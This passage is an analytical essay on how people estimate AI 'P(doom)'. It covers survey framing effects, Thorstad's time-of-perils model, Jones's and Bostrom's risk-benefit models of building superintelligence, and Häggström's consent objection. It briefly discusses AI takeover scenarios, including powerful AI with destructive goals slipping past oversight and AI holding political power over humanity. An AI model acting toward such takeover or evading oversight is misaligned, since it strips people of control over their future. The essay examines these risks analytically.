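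- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: some powerful AI systems have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity needs only one of these four to work. To find P(doom), a person estimates the chance that the first fails, then the chance that each later one fails if all the earlier ones have failed, and multiplies the four results. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four weighted coins, where humanity survives as soon as one lands heads. If each coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

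They calculate P(doom) for five imaginary people. A "strong optimist" gives each story a 90% chance of success if the earlier ones fail, a "moderate optimist" gives each 50%, and a "pessimist" gives each 10%. An "alignment fan" gives the four stories 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, and a "cultural plateau fan" gives them 5%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The same estimates also determine how likely each kind of survival is:

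| Person | AI never becomes extremely powerful | Humanity survives extremely powerful AI | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 99% | 0.99% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 75% | 18.8% | 6.3% |
| Alignment fan | 28% | 50.4% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 33.5% | 18.6% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 19% | 15.4% | 65.6% |

If utopia requires extremely powerful AI, the third column shows the highest probability each person can give it. The strong optimist is almost certain that humanity will survive, but must give utopia less than 1% because they expect AI progress to stall or humanity to ban AI. The pessimist can give utopia up to 15%. Anyone who thinks weaker AI could bring about most of a utopia can give it a higher probability.

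Even the third column includes futures that few people would welcome. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as failures to survive. But they count a world as surviving if AI systems hold political power over humanity and leave people free in their private lives. If that arrangement were permanent, humanity would have lost the ability to decide its own future, which is doom as defined here. One author's P(doom) and another's P(survival) can therefore include some of the same futures.

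The estimates also cover the next few thousand years. A 0.01% chance of destruction each year adds up to less than 1% by 2100 but about 26% over 3,000 years. A P(doom) from this method therefore can't be added directly to someone else's P(utopia) for 2100.

Cappelen and colleagues argue that P(doom) is at least 5% on fairly cautious assumptions. Even someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance would need 75% confidence that alignment or oversight will work to keep P(doom) down to 5%. They doubt that anyone should be so confident in oversight, because every safety measure has some chance of failing and small risks accumulate over thousands of years. This argument is weaker if the yearly risk would fall quickly towards zero once people got through the first few decades of very powerful AI, because the total risk might then stay small.

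### Why people's answers often fail to add up

In 1994, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory to explain why people's probabilities so often total more than 100%. They argued that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description brings some evidence to mind, which Tversky and Koehler called its support, and people compare the support for one description with the support for its alternative:

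P(A rather than B) = support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

Naming the parts of an event, which psychologists call unpacking it, usually makes the event seem more likely. In one experiment, Stanford students gave an average probability of 58% that a randomly chosen American death had a natural cause. When the question split natural causes into heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the average answers were 22%, 18% and 33%. These add up to 73%, even though the three parts cover exactly the same deaths as the whole.

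The same thing can happen with forecasts about AI. Suppose detailed descriptions of doom, utopia and a middle outcome have supports of 2, 4 and 6 in a person's mind. An interviewer asks about each in turn, and the person weighs it against "anything else". That phrase is vague, so it has less support than the two alternatives would have if the interviewer named them.

| Question | Support for the outcome | Support for "anything else" | Support if named | Answer |
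|---|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is doom? | 2 | 6 | 10 | 25% |
| How likely is utopia? | 4 | 5 | 8 | 44% |
| How likely is a middle outcome? | 6 | 4 | 6 | 60% |

The answers total 129%. If the person had compared all three descriptions at once, they would have given 17%, 33% and 50%. An interviewer who asks only for a P(doom) may therefore get a higher number than one who also describes the alternatives. A writer could also raise the number by listing six ways for AI to kill everyone, or lower it by listing four stories in which people survive.

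Making people divide 100% among several outcomes, as AI Impacts did, guarantees that the total is right, but the individual numbers can still be wrong because the choice of categories affects the answers. The decision researchers Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found in 2005 that people lean towards giving equal shares to the categories they see. Two of the five categories in the AI Impacts question were extreme, so equal shares would put 40% on the extremes. With only three categories, for doom, utopia and everything else, equal shares would put 67% on the extremes. The AI Impacts respondents put an average of 32% there, and might have put more with three categories, even if their beliefs had been the same.

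Answers about timing also depend on how the question is asked. The 50% point for high-level machine intelligence was 34 years away when Grace and colleagues gave respondents years and asked for probabilities, but 17 years away when they gave probabilities and asked for years. If the yearly chance is constant, these answers imply a 42% and a 67% chance, respectively, of such machines by 2050, so any forecast of doom or utopia by then would rise by more than half because of the format alone. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also produced later dates when they gave respondents the years.

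The gap between automating every task and automating every occupation exceeded 60 years in all three surveys. This gap is even harder to defend, since an occupation is roughly a collection of tasks. Different people answered each version, so the results show that the group's average forecast depends heavily on which version of the question is asked, but not that any one person's beliefs were incoherent.

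Wording affected the answers about catastrophe too. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on how Grace and colleagues worded the question. The effect was much larger in a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents answered in percentages. It was roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower, when they gave odds of "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. The examples may have drawn people towards tiny numbers, and percentages may discourage answers below 1%. A person who would give either answer depending on the format doesn't have a definite credence to add to another.

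### Coherent numbers can still be wrong

In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Their probabilities added up, with 95% for the alternative, but the forecast was a poor guide to what AI was about to do. A single 5% event can happen by chance, but Alexander writes that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. The best AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions, so general forecasting skill evidently doesn't carry over very well to predicting AI progress.

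Conditional forecasts may be weaker still. About a year before Alexander's post, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI forecasters did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" Every estimate of what follows from superintelligence is a conditional forecast. The Institute is now testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens, but a P(doom) can't be checked this way.

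Precise figures don't solve the problem either. The blogger Liam Robins published a P(doom) of 3.38% in 2025 and one of 17.42% about a year later, explaining the second in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026). New evidence can justify a large revision, so changing his mind was not incoherent. But an estimate that can grow fivefold in a year is too uncertain to justify two decimal places.

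## Whether high risk now fits with a vast good future

Credences that sum to 100% can still conflict with a person's other beliefs. Suppose Ines gives extinction a 20% chance this century and a utopian outcome a 50% chance. Her numbers are coherent, with 30% left for a middle outcome. But a utopian outcome has to last. If every century were as dangerous as this one, humanity would have only an 11% chance of surviving ten of them (0.8¹⁰), and a utopia lasting a thousand years could not be more likely than that. To keep her 50%, Ines has to believe that the risk over the nine centuries after this one will average no more than about 5% per century.

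### A dangerous future is a short one

The philosopher David Thorstad examined this tension in a paper on "existential risk pessimism", the view that humanity faces a very high risk of catastrophe this century. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, sets the risk at 20% and starts from a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. The model assumes that every century of human existence has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving two centuries is then (1 − r)², the chance of surviving three is (1 − r)³, and so on. Adding up the value of all future centuries, each weighted by the chance of reaching its end, gives:

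expected value of the future = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

The whole future is worth four times as much as one century if r is 20%, and 999 times as much if r is 0.1%.

Thorstad used the model to question a common argument for making extinction prevention an overwhelming priority. In this model, halving this century's risk has the same value, half a century of human existence, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. The larger cut is more likely to prevent extinction, but the future it saves is shorter, and the two effects cancel exactly.

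Later centuries might be much better than this one, a possibility Thorstad also considers. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century from now is ten times as valuable as the present one and the twentieth is twenty times as valuable, the expected value of the future at a constant 20% risk per century is still only 20v. If value grows with the square of time, the figure is 180v, and faster growth would raise it further. If AI made every future century a thousand times as good as the present one, the expected value would be 4,000v at the same risk. A vast expected value therefore doesn't strictly require safety, but this level of risk is hard to reconcile with a lasting utopia, because humanity would survive for only four more centuries on average.

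### One dangerous century, then safety

Most people who give doom a 20% chance don't expect every later century to be as dangerous. They usually believe in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", in which humanity has gained the power to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control that power. They think that if humanity gets through this period, the risk will fall and stay low.

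This changes the result enormously. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every century after it. The future is then worth:

0.8 × v + 0.8 × 999v = 800v

That is 200 times the value under a constant 20% risk, even though the risk this century is the same. This higher value also restores the case for prevention, since cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% now adds 20v instead of 0.1v.

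Thorstad's formula for the time of perils shows that the dangerous period has to be short and the later risk very low. The table gives the value of the future in multiples of v, assuming a 20% risk in each dangerous century.

| Dangerous centuries | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 800 | 8,000 |
| 5 | 35 | 330 | 3,279 |
| 10 | 14 | 111 | 1,077 |
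| 20 | 5 | 15 | 119 |

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. Pessimists think the risk is high because new technologies have given people unprecedented destructive power. Future technologies will probably be more powerful still, so by the same reasoning the risk should rise. Thorstad examines three reasons people give for expecting it to fall instead.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, for example by acting together instead of as rival nations. Thorstad replies that several countries each contain at least 5% of the world's people. If such a country began to care about everyone, it would have at most 20 times as many people to protect, but pessimists need the risk to fall by a factor of hundreds.

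In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, people value extra consumption less and spend more on safety as they grow richer. Thorstad calls this probably the best of the arguments. He objects that the danger in the model comes from consumption, while pessimists mostly fear new technology. Safety research can also create dangers. For example, a technology for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could send one towards it. And the model assumes that societies spend the ideal amount on safety, although each country has an incentive to leave the expense to others.

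The last hope is that people will settle other planets. This would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks over the next century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six for existential risk as a whole. Thorstad finds it hard to imagine a superintelligence that takes over the Earth and then loses to "a few stubborn Martian colonists".

### Superintelligence as the source of both danger and safety

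Thorstad doesn't assess the idea that AI could end the time of perils by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. He mentions it in a footnote and says that it raises too many questions for one paper to settle. But for people who expect superintelligence, this is the main reason to think the risk will fall, and his objections to the arguments from wisdom, wealth and space don't apply to it.

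The researcher Carl Shulman listed several ways today's high risk could later fall in a 2022 forum comment, which *Duration of the time of perils* reproduces. Aligned AI could block threats from misaligned AI. Cheap detectors and barriers could make civilization immune to engineered diseases. AI police systems could enforce a ban on wars with weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

On this view, building superintelligence might kill everyone, but if it doesn't, the superintelligence protects humanity from almost everything else. Expecting superintelligence can therefore lead a person both to give doom a 20% chance and to expect a vast future if humanity survives.

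The belief that safety would last still needs a separate argument. A risk of 0.1% a century means the protection fails about once in 100,000 years, and no human institution has lasted a tenth as long. Software might do better, because it doesn't age and can check its own copies for errors. But a system that could enforce good rules for that long could also enforce bad ones, and rules that people could never change would amount to doom. Anyone who expects superintelligence to make utopia last has to explain how the system could be almost impossible to break and still let people redirect it.

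The same belief has a surprising effect on decisions about timing. Suppose humanity would face a 2% risk of extinction every century without superintelligence. The future would then be worth 49v. If superintelligence brought the later risk down to 0.1%, building it now would be worth 800v at a 20% chance of extinction, and would still be slightly better than never building it at a 95% chance. But suppose a century of safety research would reduce the danger of building it from 20% to 5%. Waiting would then be worth:

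0.98 × (v + 0.95 × 1,000v) = 932v

Belief in a vast future can justify taking an enormous risk if the only alternative is never to build superintelligence, but it can also justify a long delay if waiting makes superintelligence safer. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the danger of launching AGI against the danger of other disasters during the wait. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He adds that people who care only about their own survival should accept even more risk.

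### How much risk would the benefits justify?

Is it consistent to give doom a 10% or 20% chance and build the technology anyway? That depends on how much better a good outcome would be than the present. Let extinction be worth 0, the present way of life 1 and a good outcome G. If those are the only possibilities, building is better when:

(1 − P(doom)) × G > 1

G has to be more than 1.11 if the chance of doom is 10%, and more than 1.25 if it is 20%. Beating 1.25 may not be easy if the benefit is mainly wealth, though someone who expects utopia might think it absurdly easy.

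In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones models a society that has to decide how much risk of extinction to accept in return for faster growth. The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, written γ here and θ in the Ramsey rule. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being approaches a ceiling.

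To see how high the ceiling is, Jones uses the amounts that Americans pay to reduce their chance of dying. These imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption. If γ is 2 and c is consumption as a multiple of today's level, well-being is:

u = 7 − 1/c

Today c is 1, so u is 6. Infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. G therefore can't exceed 7 ÷ 6, or about 1.17, which is enough to justify a 10% risk of extinction but not a 20% risk. This overstates the gain from AI, since ordinary growth would deliver part of it anyway. Once Jones allows for growth of 2% a year, the highest acceptable risk falls to about 7%.

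In the simplest version of Jones's model, society can run an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. If γ is 1, society should run it for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and has a one-in-three chance of ending humanity. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with people 57% richer and a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should never turn the AI on, for either value of γ. He says he made up both yearly risks, so the results illustrate how sensitive the decision is to the assumptions and aren't a policy recommendation.

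A second version treats the risk as a single gamble and also counts longer lives as a benefit. Jones supposes that AI might cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest extinction risk that society should accept.

| How fast extra consumption loses value | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
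|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If γ is 2 or 3, longer lives matter far more than unlimited wealth, because extra consumption quickly loses value while, in the model, an extra year of life is worth as much as any other. So someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% or 20% can consistently favor building AI if they expect it to double lifespans, but probably not if they expect it mainly to make people rich. Amodei's 25% for a bad outcome, if it meant extinction, would fall just below the highest risk the model accepts in exchange for doubled lifespans.

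Giving later years more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk. In Jones's calculations, it lowers the acceptable risk for infinite consumption at γ = 2 from 7% to 3%, because humanity has more to lose. If people also live longer, the same change raises it from 30% to 91%, because everyone born later would benefit from longer lives too. A limit that varies this much with the assumptions is a poor basis for confidence in any particular gamble.

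Jones also notes that the model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, while many people think extinction is much worse. The model also leaves out the possibility that society could make AI safer before using it. Houlden (2024) extends the model in *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* to explore such questions. After he corrected an error in his code in August 2025, his results showed that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

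### Bostrom's case for going ahead

Nick Bostrom became known partly for arguing that extinction would be uniquely terrible because it would prevent so many future lives. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) sets those lives aside and asks what would be best for people who are alive now. Bostrom thinks developing superintelligence is more like a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease than like Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people already die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die if nothing changes.

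His simplest calculation gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, he assumes that medicine will keep everyone's chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which works out at about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately, with a probability x of killing everyone, increases life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%. That limit depends heavily on the medical assumption. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

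People could also wait for safety research to reduce the danger, though some would die in the meantime. Bostrom's model balances these effects. Let m₀ be a person's yearly chance of dying before the launch, m₁ the chance after a successful one, and k the rate at which the danger of launching falls. The best time to launch is when that danger has dropped to:

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + k)

With his life expectancies, the yearly chance of dying is 2.5% before launch (m₀) and about 0.07% after it (m₁). If safety research cuts the danger by 10% a year (k is about 0.105), people should launch once the chance that launching kills everyone is down to 19%.

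That figure is so high because each person is already likely to die within decades, while humanity as a whole is not. Suppose the aim is for humanity to survive, and other disasters have a 0.1% chance each year of causing extinction before the launch and none after it. By the same formula, waiting is then best until the danger is below 1%. In the table of waiting times, the first two columns of results are Bostrom's, and the last applies his formula to this example.

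| Danger if launched today | Best wait for people alive now | Same, if they value later years 3% less each year | Best wait for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 16 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 29 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 38 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 42 years |

So two people could agree on every probability and still disagree by decades about when to launch, because one cares about humanity's survival and the other about the survival of people alive today.

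Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can study the real system instead of its weaker predecessors. He therefore favors moving quickly until then and pausing for a few months or years before full use, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that medicine would soon slow aging by 90% without AGI.

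He also warns that a badly designed pause could do harm, for instance by driving research into secret military programs, and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. Readers may forget that qualification. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, titled his summary of the paper "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, critics questioned the decision to count only the well-being of people alive today. One pointed out that many of those people want their children to flourish and the world to continue, which a count of healthy years leaves out. Another argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have bet humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he saw the focus on existing people as one part of a more plausible view and worth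 studying separately, but wasn't defending it as correct or as the view he would endorse all things considered.

### Who may take the gamble

Nobody could opt out of a superintelligence that might kill everyone, whereas a patient can refuse an operation. No level of risk would suit everybody either, because people have different reasons to accept or refuse it. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and should generally want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. Jones similarly expects poor people to be more willing than rich people to risk their lives for higher living standards.

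In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that the central failing of Bostrom's paper is that it says nothing about consent and replaces what people want with an estimate of what would be good for them. He thinks that if you asked ordinary people what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, most would find the question crazy. He thinks the builders of superintelligence should first obtain consent from "a solid majority of the world's population", though he doesn't demand that everyone agree, since that would amount to a ban.

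Häggström also doubts that Bostrom can avoid responsibility by saying he only worked out what follows from one moral view. Bostrom chose to publish that analysis first and leave future generations for later work, and Häggström fears that policymakers will take it literally. In the online discussion, Bostrom defended studying the consequences of a choice separately from who should make it.

An earlier paper, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025), opens with a taxi driver waiting at a rising bridge with a family in the back. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. If he loves speed so much that he would gladly take that risk himself, his beliefs and desires are consistent, but he still has no right to jump without asking his passengers. Similarly, a person who gives doom a 20% chance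 and builds superintelligence may be reasoning consistently and still be wronging everyone else.

Waiting also harms people who never agreed to it. About 170,000 people die each day, so about 62 million would die during a year's delay. But a launch would prevent only some of those deaths, and only if it went well. Many people also think that exposing someone to a new danger needs a stronger justification than failing to rescue them from an existing one. Requiring majority consent would still let some people risk the lives of others, including children too young to vote, but it would at least prevent a single company from making the decision alone.

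An executive at such a company might answer that a rival will take the gamble if she doesn't. If she puts the chance of doom at 20% with her company in the race and 22% without it, she can believe that building superintelligence makes everyone slightly safer. Five companies could each believe this about themselves. If their race had raised the chance of doom from 5% to 20%, each would be taking credit for a two-point reduction in a risk they had increased together. Her argument would be more convincing if she were also trying to get all five to stop.
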